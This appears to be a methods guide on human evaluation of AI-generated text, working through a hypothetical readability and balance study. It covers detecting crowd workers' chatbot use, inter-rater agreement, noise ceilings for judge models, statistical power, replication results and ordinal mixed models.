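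Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that its check for AI use has a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of flagged answers really involved AI, and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of honest answers. The precision would be much lower where AI use is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers involve AI, the check will wrongly flag about 59 of the other 9,900. Even if it catches all 100, only 63% of the flagged answers will involve AI. Lin (2026) adds in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against people trying to beat them.

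### Video checks and two-stage recruitment

On the Survey Data Quality Lab, a website that accompanies Celebi and colleagues' paper, participants pass a video check by correctly typing four numbers from a short clip. The task is quick for most people, but it disadvantages those with poor eyesight or slow connections. The evidence that such tasks still stop agents is weak. Zhang and colleagues included tests that required sight or hearing, but none was among the five that worked. The unsuccessful tests either caught fewer than 5% of agents or rejected more than 16% of people.

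Researchers can also watch raters by webcam or in a live call. Rilla and colleagues consider live sessions the strongest form of verification, but these sessions take a lot of staff time and raise privacy concerns. They could also distort balance ratings, since people may be less frank about politics when a researcher is watching.

Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting in two stages. Researchers first run a baseline study open to many people, then limit the main study to those who gave good data. This is promising because a few people account for much of the AI use. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate in the Prolific records would fall from 1.0% to 0.4%. That is a best case, because Sehgal and colleagues identified those users in hindsight. A single recruiting survey would miss many of them, since even regular users ask AI for help in only some of their studies.

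Running two stages costs more, and some people will not return for the second. The method can also exclude honest raters, since someone with limited English may use a chatbot to translate or polish a written answer but still read the study's texts honestly. Excluding such people would inflate the readability scores, just as screening for strong readers would.

### How much carries over to clicked ratings

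Most of this evidence concerns written answers, whereas the raters in the example study only click. Clicking "fair" is quicker than asking a chatbot, but a chatbot can save a rater from reading 250 words, and a click leaves no pasted text for researchers to find. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* states that its check for chatbot help works only on free-text questions.

The Prolific records are the most direct evidence. Of the chatbot-assisted submissions, 53% involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal answers. Chatbots therefore helped with fixed-format answers in about 0.5% of all submissions. This is reassuring for a study on Prolific, although people may be more tempted to use a chatbot when rating long texts than on the average task.

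People who use AI for written answers do not necessarily use it for the rest of a survey. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Many of the suspected users had probably answered it themselves, carelessly. In a rating study, such people would add noise but not AI-generated ratings. Their lower accuracy may partly reflect the platform, though, because about nine in ten of them came from Mechanical Turk, where careless clicking was common anyway.

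Zhang and colleagues tested whether suspected AI responses shift ratings that respondents give by clicking. Respondents who failed the AI tests rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than those who passed did, with averages of 2.47 and 1.04. When those who failed were excluded, the Mechanical Turk average no longer differed significantly from that of the people tested in person. Exclusions can therefore matter, but this is weak evidence that AI influenced the ratings, because people who use AI in surveys presumably do find it more acceptable.

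AI use threatens the comprehension questions in the example study more than the ratings. The questions have right answers, and a chatbot can usually find them even when the text is too dense for a human reader. Raters who got their answers from a chatbot would make a hard text look as understandable as an easy one. Raters are most tempted to use AI for the final sentences on each side's case, because those are written answers.

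The example study already recruits in two stages, so most of its defences belong in the recruiting survey. The researchers ask people not to use AI, explain why, and have them agree. They then ask for a sentence or two about an everyday subject, telling people that their typing will be recorded. They invite only those who typed their answer to the main study. There, the researchers allow copying but record it, and at the end they ask everyone whether they used AI, telling them that their answer will not affect their pay.

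If a rater copies two or more whole texts from the page, or admits to using AI to choose ratings, a spare rater rates the same texts in the same order. The researchers still pay the first rater, and they calculate the scores twice, once with each rater's ratings. If B leads A only with the first rater's ratings, B's developers should not rely on that lead.

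## How far raters agree, and how many raters and texts are needed

Once the researchers have dealt with careless raters and AI use, the example study has 432 readability ratings and 432 balance ratings. They still need to know how far the raters agreed, because an average of six ratings means little if six other raters would have produced a very different average.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when the ratings are nearly useless. Suppose two raters read the same ten texts, and each marks nine "easy" and one "hard", but they choose different texts as the hard one. They agree on 80% of the texts but disagree about which one is hard. Percentage agreement has the same weakness in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, where human graders agreed 85% of the time.

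Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

On a rating scale, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement is the average squared difference over pairs of ratings of the same text, and expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of ratings in the study, regardless of text. If "easy" counts as 4 and "hard" as 2, the two raters differ by two points on two texts out of ten, so the observed disagreement is (4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.8. The expected disagreement, over all pairs of the 20 ratings, is 0.758. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.758, or about −0.06, which is no better than chance.

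Alpha also depends on the texts. Adding two dense legal texts that both raters mark "very hard" raises alpha to 0.77, even though the raters' answers about the first ten texts stay the same. A study of clearly written texts can have a low alpha just because the texts hardly differ. Researchers can also inflate alpha by including a few terrible texts, so the example study excludes its practice text and its damaged text from the calculation.

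Krippendorff's alpha suits crowd studies because it works when each rater has read only some of the texts, and because it can treat "very easy" against "very hard" as a worse disagreement than "very easy" against "easy". Its ordinal version does not assume that the steps between answers are equal.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. Suppose the texts' true scores have a variance of 0.43, and ratings of the same text have a variance of 1.0 around its true score. The ICC for a single rating is then 0.43 ÷ 1.43, or 0.3. Alpha is usually close to the single-rating ICC.

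Researchers have to choose whether to count differences in rater harshness as error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that if one rater gives 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, the level of the scores differs but the ranking doesn't. An "absolute agreement" ICC treats that difference as error, and a "consistency" ICC ignores it. In the example study, differences in harshness add error to a single text's score because each text has its own mix of harsh and lenient raters, but they mostly cancel out in comparisons between systems.

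### From one rater to the average of several

Averaging *k* ratings divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the real differences between texts unchanged. If one rating has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average (the earlier formula for averaging two questions is the case *k* = 2):

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3, six raters give 1.8 ÷ 2.5 = 0.72, and 21 raters give 6.3 ÷ 7 = 0.90.

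| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 6 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 9 |

A value of 0.3 may be optimistic for crowd workers. The Mechanical Turk workers who scored explanations for Huang and colleagues had an alpha of 0.139, which would give six raters a reliability of 0.49. In the example study, each side's balance score for a single text comes from three raters, so even at 0.3 its reliability is 0.56, which is too low to judge one answer with much confidence.

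The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. Hiring more of them won't remove an error they share, such as a halo effect.

The same data can yield two very different agreement figures, depending on whether they describe one rater or an average of many. Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CWF*, tested six systems that write popular science for children, teenagers and adults. Ninety readers, 30 from each age group, each read an article from every system and answered 40 questions about it on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers combined the answers into three scores, one of which measured whether the article's difficulty suited the reader. For these scores, alpha was between 0.781 and 0.803, and the ICC for the average reader score was between 0.973 and 0.976.

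The 540 questionnaires covered 54 combinations of system, age group and scientific field, so each combination had about ten readers. With *k* = 10, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.973 for *r* = 0.781 and 0.976 for *r* = 0.803. The two sets of figures are therefore consistent. Alpha describes how well one reader's score matches another's, while the higher figure describes how well the average of ten readers would match the average of ten more.

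Other researchers should not expect an alpha of 0.8, because each reader's score in this study was already an average of 12 or 16 questions, which removes some of the noise before readers are compared. The alpha is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Another measure that Fu and colleagues report implies that scores from readers of the same combination had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. For alpha to be about 0.8, the true averages of the 54 combinations would then need a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. But the published averages for each system and age group all lie between 3.2 and 4.0, so nearly all of that variation would have to come from differences between the three scientific fields.

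### The noise ceiling

Unreliable ratings also make judge models look worse than they are. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, DeliberationBank, to test how well language models summarise public opinion. They collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5, wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions, which varied in size.

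A new group of 4,500 Americans rated the summaries, with six people per summary. Each person wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable for making policy it was. They also compared it with a second summary on the same four qualities. Each rating is tied to one person's opinion, so the dataset has 4,500 separate cases with one rater each.

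The researchers gave 900 of these cases to general-purpose language models, with the same instructions people had received. The models' ratings never correlated with the human ratings above 0.4. Zhu, Yang and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are not good enough to act as judges.

Even a perfect judge model could not reach a correlation of 1 with single ratings. Suppose a model always gives a text's true score, meaning the average that a very large number of raters would give it. Its correlation with one person's ratings would be the square root of those ratings' reliability, a limit called the noise ceiling. At a reliability of 0.3, the ceiling is √0.3, or about 0.55, so a correlation of 0.4 should be compared with 0.55 rather than 1.

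Dividing a judge's observed correlation with single ratings by the ceiling estimates its correlation with the true scores. If two people's ratings of the same texts correlate at 0.3, the ceiling is about 0.55, so a judge that correlates at 0.4 with single ratings would correlate at about 0.4 ÷ 0.55 = 0.73 with the true scores. That judge would also predict a person's rating better than another person's rating would.

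The actual ceiling for DeliberationBank is unknown. The models saw each rater's written opinion, so they could predict some of the differences between raters as well as between summaries, which raises the ceiling. Measuring the ceiling would have required the same people to rate the same summaries twice.

The noise ceiling probably does not explain all of the models' poor performance. Zhu, Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on 3,600 of the human cases, and it reached an average correlation of about 0.48 on the rest. The ceiling must therefore be at least roughly 0.48, well above the 0.20 or so reached by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in that comparison. The small model had the advantage of training on the same ten topics and the same pool of people. Current general-purpose models may also do better than those tested in 2025.

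One rating per case is reasonable for training a judge model, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. In a test set, however, those errors lower every judge's correlation with the ratings. To test a judge on the example study's readability ratings, the developers of system A should therefore compare it with the average of all six raters. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, averaging six raises the maximum expected correlation from 0.55 to √0.72, or 0.85.

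### When disagreement is not error

Alpha and the ICC treat all disagreement as error, so they can be misleading for balance. Suppose three supporters and three opponents of a policy rate two answers about it. The supporters all give the first answer a 4 and the second a 2, and the opponents all do the reverse. Alpha for the six raters is −0.10, which suggests that they answered at random, even though the raters on each side agree perfectly with one another.

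Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that a rating question may have several valid interpretations, so more than one rating of the same text can be reasonable. A supporter of the congestion charge might take "fairly" to refer to tone, while an opponent might take it to refer to which arguments appear. Researchers usually merge such ratings into a single correct answer when they test judge models, which discards that difference. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* similarly notes that a majority vote can label two comments "toxic" even though raters were almost evenly split on one and nearly unanimous on the other.

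The researchers in the example study therefore calculate alpha for balance separately for each side, among the three people who share a position on a text's question. If alpha is 0.3 within the sides and 0.1 overall, the raters disagree largely because they hold different positions. If both are 0.1, the rating question may be unclear, the raters may be careless, or the texts may all be about equally fair.

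Asking some raters to rate the same texts again a few weeks later can help distinguish these explanations. An opponent of the congestion charge who marks the answer "unfairly" both times probably believes it, while someone who switches from "unfairly" to "fairly" without changing their mind about the charge is adding noise. However, raters may remember their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

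### How large a difference the study can detect

Low agreement on single texts does not prevent researchers from comparing systems, because each system's score in the example study averages 144 ratings (24 questions × 6 raters). The precision of that score depends on two kinds of variation:

- The *system-by-question variance* measures how unevenly a system performs across questions. System A might write an unusually fair answer about the congestion charge and an unusually unfair one about rent control. The example assumes a variance of 0.10, or a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.
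- The *residual variance* covers the remaining disagreement between raters of the same text. The example assumes 1.0, or a standard deviation of one point.

Differences in difficulty between questions cancel out, because all three systems answer the same ones.

With these assumptions, the error variance of a system's average is 0.10/24 + 1.0/144, or 0.0111. The difference between two systems' averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is √0.0222, or 0.149 points.

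Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no real difference. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual target is 80%. To reach that target, the true difference must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The example study has a standard error of 0.149, so the smallest difference it can detect with 80% power is 2.8 × 0.149, or about 0.42 points on the five-point scale.

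| Design | Questions | Raters per text | Ratings | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 24 | 6 | 432 | 0.42 |
| Twice the raters per text | 24 | 12 | 864 | 0.35 |
| Twice the questions | 48 | 6 | 864 | 0.30 |
| Fewer raters, more questions | 72 | 2 | 432 | 0.36 |
| One rater per text | 144 | 1 | 432 | 0.35 |

Doubling the number of questions helps more than doubling the number of raters because it reduces both kinds of variation. Extra raters reduce only the residual variation, and with 24 questions, even an unlimited number of raters could not bring the detectable difference below 0.26. One rater per text on 144 questions can detect as small a difference as 12 raters per text on 24 questions, with half as many ratings.

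With one rater per text, however, only one side judges each answer. Researchers also could not tell whether an odd score came from the text or the rater, because they need repeated ratings to separate the two kinds of variance, as the Stanford chapter explains. Two raters per text, one from each side, would keep most of the gain, but it would be hard to find 72 questions on which at least 30% of people take each position, and to ask recruits about all of them. The example study uses 24 questions partly for that reason, and partly because six raters per answer give a rough idea of how each answer did.

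The smallest difference the planned study could detect depends heavily on the assumed variances. If the system-by-question variance were 0.30 instead of 0.10, that difference would be 0.55. Doubling the raters would reduce it to 0.50, while doubling the questions instead would reduce it to 0.39. A pilot with a few dozen texts and several raters per text would give rough estimates of both variances.

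The number of raters also matters, since some may consistently prefer one system, perhaps because they like its bullet points. The Stanford chapter's formula includes a separate variance for these preferences, divided by the number of raters. If that variance were 0.10, the smallest detectable difference in the planned study would rise only from 0.42 to 0.44, because 72 people take part. If six people each rated all 72 texts, the study would still have 432 ratings, but the smallest detectable difference would be 0.66.

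Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. If system B is really 0.2 points better than system A, the planned study would find a significant difference only about 27% of the time. B's measured lead would have to be at least 0.29 points to be significant, so every significant result in its favour would overstate the lead by at least about 45%. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many questions, so reliably detecting a lead of 0.2 points would take just over 100 questions.

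These figures use ratings from both sides combined. With ratings from only one side, the smallest detectable difference between systems rises to 0.53. The study is far too small to show whether a particular answer divides the sides. Detecting a one-point gap between supporters and opponents on the congestion answer alone would take about 16 raters from each side, and the study has three per side.

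### More texts or more raters per text

Studies appear to conflict on whether it is better to rate more texts or to collect more ratings per text. Riley and colleagues found in simulations with translation ratings that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make results more reproducible.

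*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) largely explains the conflict. It simulated comparisons between two models that predict how people will label a text, for example as toxic or not. The simulations were based on five sets of human labels and varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500.

The best design depended mainly on the score used to compare the models. Accuracy counts how often a model's label matches the majority's. On the toxicity data, it needed 2,500 ratings to separate the two models and worked best with one rating per item. Another score compares the full spread of answers, so a model gets credit for predicting that 60% of people will call a comment toxic. This score needed only 1,000 ratings but worked best with 120 per item. Across the datasets, the designs that separated the models with the fewest ratings almost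 always had more than ten raters per item.

The difference makes sense because one rating cannot show how divided people are about a text. Researchers estimating a system's average score do better with many texts and few raters each, but they need many raters per text to measure how opinion splits on each one. The example study estimates average scores, so its calculation agrees with Riley and colleagues.

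These simulations have limits as a guide to rating studies. They used labels without any order, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and the researchers could not afford to check the results by collecting new data. The simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), modeled how the same raters behave across items. The best number of raters then rose from 40 to 100 per item on a set of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data, each for one particular way of scoring. Ratings from the same person are partly redundant, so a study needs more ratings than it would if each came from a different person.

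*GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes an older automated service, GENIE, that compared systems and put the preference for more texts into practice. Developers submitted their systems' texts, Mechanical Turk workers rated them, and GENIE published a ranking. It handled about 50 submissions from ten research groups.

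Before choosing a design, the GENIE team had workers rate one model's answers to 360 school science questions, with three workers per answer, and repeated this on three weekdays. The average score was broadly stable from day to day. Averages of five-point ratings were slightly steadier than yes-or-no ratings or majority votes. The number of answers rated mattered most. When the team resampled the data, one rating per answer gave noticeably less variable scores than three ratings each on a third as many answers.

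GENIE therefore collected one rating for each of 300 to 800 texts per submission, at a cost of about $350 to $600. Researchers can use its reported limits on the standard error to plan a study without a pilot. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.5, so the average of 800 independent ratings has a standard error of at most 0.5 ÷ √800, or 1.8 percentage points.

### What happens when another laboratory repeats a study

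GENIE used the same platform, instructions and starting hour on all three days, so its stable scores were not very surprising. Getting the same result with a different team and different raters is a harder test. ReproHum, a multi-laboratory project, repeats published human evaluations of generated text with help from the original researchers.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on eight of these repetitions. One covered readability. Five people had rated questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5, where readability meant correct grammar and clear language. A second team repeated the study three years after its publication:

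| Source of the questions and answers | Original score | Score on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| The new system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| An existing system | 4.08 | 3.14 |

Every score fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 points, but the ranking stayed the same. The new system led the existing one by 0.63 points originally and 0.71 on repetition. The second group of raters may have been harsher, which would lower all the scores but preserve most of the differences between them.

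Fluency ratings have a mixed record. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) had people rate the fluency of scientific definitions written by three models. As in the readability study, the scores were lower than in the original study, but the relative results were comparable.

Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce the results of an earlier fluency study. Raters in that study compared passages from different systems and could call them equally fluent. The new raters chose that option less often and tended to prefer one of the passages. Dinkar and colleagues then tried a broader range of raters, the same raters at different times, and a different definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had probably collected too few ratings and that its task may have been ambiguous.

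Results for other qualities varied even more. Belz, Thomson and colleagues describe a repeat of a study in which people judged how informative summaries were, and all four systems scored almost the same as they had originally. In another repeated study, people rated from 0 to 100 how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning. The system that came first out of six in the original study, with 90, came last in the repeat, with 46. Only 6 of the 15 pairwise rankings stayed the same.

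The least reproducible scores came from a task in which two people checked each scientific definition for factual errors. In the original study, both found an error in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's. When the study was repeated, the figures were 57% and 54%. Looking up facts takes effort and skill, so two raters may be too few even with 300 definitions. Having few raters has a similar effect in the example study, where adding texts does not cancel out the individual habits of the six raters.

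When two laboratories repeat the same study and get opposite results, Belz, Thomson and colleagues also have language models do the ratings. Earlier work found that the models tend to agree strongly with one repetition and disagree with the other. The researchers treat this as evidence about which result is more typical, without suggesting that the other team did poor work. The method is circular, though, if the human ratings are meant to test language models as judges.

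The developers of systems A, B and C should compare systems only within the same study. Suppose B scores 3.9 for readability this year and a new version scores 4.3 with different raters next year. That gain of 0.4 is smaller than any of the drops in the repeated readability study, where the texts had not changed. The developers should mix the old version's answers with the new ones and have the same raters score both.

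## Combining ratings into a score for each system

The simplest way to score systems A, B and C is to number the five answers from 1 to 5 and average each system's 144 ratings on each rating question. The examples below are mostly about readability, because balance also needs separate scores for each side.

### What an average hides

On a five-point scale, a text gets an average of 3 if six raters all choose the middle answer, or if three choose the lowest and three choose the highest. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* that nobody in a split group like this gave a 3. The same average can therefore come from a mediocre text or from one that divides its readers, and in the second case the researchers should find out why.

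The median, or middle rating, uses only the order of the answers, but it loses even more information. A system with 55% "easy" and 45% "very easy" ratings has the same median, "easy", as one with 55% "easy" and 45% "very hard".

Averages can also mislead when one group has more answers at both ends of the scale. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) invent a survey that asks 100 Marines and 100 students how often they feel sad, with higher scores meaning more sadness. The students average 3.62 out of 5 and the Marines 2.75, but more Marines than students say they are always sad (30 to 20), and more also say they never are (40 to 5). Schnuerch and colleagues recommend comparing averages only when one group is ahead at every point on the scale. Researchers can let readers check this by publishing the share of ratings at each answer beside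 every average.

### Whether the steps are equal

An average treats the step from "neither" to "easy" as equal to the step from "easy" to "very easy". Suppose all of A's ratings are "easy", while half of B's are "neither" and half are "very easy". If "neither", "easy" and "very easy" are scored 3, 4 and 5, both systems average 4. Scoring "very easy" as 6 would raise B's average to 4.5, above A's, and scoring it as 4.5 would lower B's average to 3.75, below A's.

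Most researchers assume equal steps anyway. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ratings relied on this assumption. Nearly half of the 319 were "non-parametric" tests, which many researchers choose because they seem to assume less. Some of these tests still subtract one rating from another, which only makes sense if the steps are equal.

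Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, show that averages can reverse a rater's true preference even when the steps on the scale are equal, because a five-point scale rounds opinions off. Suppose a rater privately values texts from 0 to 5 and rounds up. Two texts from system A, each valued at 2.9, get a 3. Two texts from system B, valued at 2.1 and 3.1, get a 3 and a 4. The rater values A's texts more on average (2.9 versus 2.6), but B's average rating is higher (3.5 versus 3). This reversal can only happen when the true gap is less than one point, but most real gaps between systems are that small.

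They also had 90 crowd workers read stories by a person and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They expected five results, including that workers would prefer each size of GPT-3 to the next smaller one. Ratings on a five-point scale confirmed only two of these results, but all five appeared when workers instead estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another.

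The experiment is weaker evidence against averages than it looks. The average ratings put the four model sizes in the expected order, though two of the gaps were not statistically significant. Workers also rated the largest model above the human writer. This was counted as a failure, but it may have been their honest opinion. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a lack of data cannot explain the failures because their tests had nearly 100% power at the observed gaps, but tests with that much power would have found those gaps significant. Their alternative to averaging also measures only how likely one system is to be better, not how much better it is.

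An ordinal analysis uses only the order of the answers, so it does not assume equal steps between them. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) compared this method with an interval analysis, which assumes equal steps. They simulated ratings of two systems, based on real ratings of generated text. The ordinal analysis always detected real differences more often, and did about as well with 50 texts per system as the interval analysis did with 100. However, Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from an ordinal model, which gave the ordinal analysis an advantage. They also simulated only real differences, so their results do not show how often either method finds a difference that isn't there.

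A larger simulation, *A Simulation Study to Compare Inferential Properties when Modelling Ordinal Outcomes* (Inerle, Pauly and Berger, 2026), compared five kinds of analysis in 4,032 settings. The ordinary linear model and the standard ordinal model were the most reliable, and they detected real effects about equally well. The simulation did not include repeated ratings from the same people, which may partly explain the difference from Howcroft and Rieser's result. In some settings with lopsided ratings, both models nearly always falsely detected a difference in level between groups that differed only in how spread out their opinions were. Ratings of AI text are often lopsided, because most of them are "easy" or "very easy".

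Syiem and Velloso, for example, reanalyzed data from a study of four ways of learning a puzzle. The original study used an ordinary analysis and found no difference between the methods on any of nine questions about workload. Syiem and Velloso used an ordinal analysis to compare three of the methods with the fourth, and found significant differences on two questions. But they made 27 comparisons, and one or two of those would be significant by chance.

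Some statisticians defend the average outright. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* summarises a review by Geoff Norman, a medical education researcher, who found with real and simulated data that ordinary tests give sound results on rating scales. Another simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, found only a modest loss of power compared with continuous measurements and suggested samples about 25% larger to make up for it. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) adds that ordinal methods also make assumptions, usually that the opinions behind the answers follow a bell-shaped distribution. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes a middle position and recommends checking whether an analysis's assumptions are plausible for the data at hand instead of banning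 averages for every rating scale.

Researchers who only want to rank systems can often avoid the dispute. If B has a larger share of ratings than A at "very easy", at "easy" or better, and so on down the scale, B will have the higher average under any scoring that gives easier answers higher numbers. The size of B's lead still depends on the numbers chosen. Taylor and colleagues similarly accept averages for ranking but not for measuring distances.

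### Harsh and lenient raters

Differences between raters can do more damage than unequal steps. Suppose a harsh rater and a lenient rater both think A's answers are one point better than B's, but the harsh one happens to get most of A's:

| | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater | Five, each rated 3 | One, rated 2 |
| Lenient rater | One, rated 5 | Five, each rated 4 |
| Plain average | 3.33 | 3.67 |
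| Average after centring | +0.28 | −0.28 |

B has the higher plain average, although both raters preferred A. Centring corrects the order by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. The harsh rater's average is 2.83, so each 3 becomes +0.17 and the 2 becomes −0.83. The lenient rater's average is 4.17, so the 5 becomes +0.83 and each 4 becomes −0.17.

A's lead is now 0.56 points, when it should be 1. The harsh rater's average was low partly because of harshness, but it would have been even lower if most of the answers had come from B. Centring therefore removed part of A's real advantage.

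In more extreme cases, centring ranks texts in the wrong order. Suppose one rater reads only good texts and gives five 5s and a 4. Another reads mostly terrible ones and gives five 1s and a 3. After centring, the 4 becomes −0.83 and the 3 becomes +1.67, so the mediocre text ranks above the good one. A rater who gives six excellent texts a 5 each contributes only zeros.

Some researchers also divide each rater's centred scores by their standard deviation (z-scoring). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that this may not make raters comparable. With six texts per rater, it can also be impossible, because a rater who honestly marks all six "easy" has a standard deviation of zero.

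The example study doesn't need centring to compare systems, because every rater reads two texts from each system. The researchers should also avoid centring when scoring single texts, because it would lower the score of a text that happened to share a list with five good ones.

### The ordinal mixed model

A statistical model can estimate harshness and quality together instead of subtracting one before measuring the other. In the example of the two raters, even a simple linear model with a term for each rater and each system would give A its full lead of one point. The ordinal mixed model does the same job without assuming equal steps:

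logit P(rating ≤ *c*) = threshold<sub>*c*</sub> − (system + rater + question)

The left side is the chance that a rating is at or below answer *c*, such as "easy" or worse. The logit turns that chance into the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so that 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes 1. The terms on the right are:

- The *thresholds* are the borders between neighbouring answers on a hidden scale of reading ease. Five answers have four borders, and the model estimates each from the data, so the steps can differ in size.
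- The *system* term is how much easier or harder a system's texts are than those of a reference system. This is the result the developers want.
- The *rater* term is high for lenient raters and low for harsh ones.
- The *question* term is high for contested questions that are easy to write about clearly, whichever system answers.

The minus sign is there because a better system or a more lenient rater makes a low rating less likely. The model is "mixed" because it treats the systems as fixed and the raters and questions as samples from larger populations. It therefore pulls its estimate for a rater who gave only a few ratings towards the average, so six harsh ratings don't count as proof that a rater is very harsh.

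Suppose the thresholds for readability are −4, −2.5, −1 and 1, system A is the reference at 0, and system B's term is 0.8. For an average rater and question, the chance that one of A's answers is rated "neither" or worse has a logit of −1, which is 27%. The other 73% of ratings are "easy" or "very easy". For B the logit is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8, so 14% of ratings are "neither" or worse and 86% are "easy" or "very easy".

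Instead of the 0.8, lay readers should be told that raters would find about 86 of every 100 answers from B easy or very easy to read, compared with 73 from A. The usual alternative is an odds ratio, here *e*<sup>0.8</sup> or about 2.2, but many people would misread that as "2.2 times as likely". The same model implies average ratings of about 3.9 for A and 4.3 for B, so researchers can also report the result in points.

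Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) show in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* how easily such results can mislead. They had 150 people on Prolific rate therapists' and three language models' answers to mental health questions for clarity and four other qualities. They fitted an ordinal mixed model to the difference between each AI rating and the matching therapist rating. Gemini's coefficient relative to ChatGPT was −1.16, an odds ratio of 0.31. If, for example, ChatGPT's answers were rated above the therapists' 60% of the time, Gemini's would be rated above them about 32% of the time.

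Wang and colleagues report the estimate of −1.16 as a general finding that people rated Gemini lower. But their model let the gap between systems vary with people's experience of therapy, so this estimate applies only to people who had never had any. For those with less than a year of therapy, the model adds 1.75, which puts Gemini ahead by 0.59. Calculating percentages for each group would have made this difference obvious. Subtracting the ratings before fitting the ordinal model also assumes equal steps between ratings, which such a model is meant to avoid.

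These models also need a fair amount of data. Wang and colleagues did not fit theirs to the ratings of 23 therapists because the results would have been too unstable. Their model had many terms for age, education and other characteristics, which the example study can leave out.

The standard model assumes that a better system shifts ratings upwards by the same amount at every threshold. This assumption fails if system B gets more "very easy" *and* more "very hard" ratings than system A. More flexible models allow for that, but they are less reliable in small studies. In one of the simulations by Inerle and colleagues, with 250 ratings on a seven-point scale, a flexible model gave false positives about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Inerle and colleagues recommend the standard model unless there is a clear reason against it.

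The example study will report plain averages with the share of ratings at each answer, and fit the ordinal mixed model as a check. If the averages and the model put different systems first, the researchers should look at the shares before reporting which system is better.

### Scores from paired choices

If raters choose between two texts, there are no scale points to average. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a score such that the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other:

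ln(P(A beats B) ÷ P(B beats A)) = score of A − score of B

If raters prefer A's text to B's 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A should lead C by 2.20, which means odds of 9 to 1 and a 90% win rate. Researchers can use this to rank many systems without comparing every pair, and can test the model by checking whether A beats C about 90% of the time. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

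Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. A system that wins every comparison has no finite score. The model also handles circular results poorly, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise the more practical problem that a narrow loss and a disastrous one count the same, so a system could win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails catastrophically.

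The main annual machine translation competition ranked systems from paired preferences until 2016. The organizers then tried ratings from 0 to 100, found that these gave similar rankings, and adopted them from 2017 because the ratings also showed how good each system was.

### Models that look for one true answer

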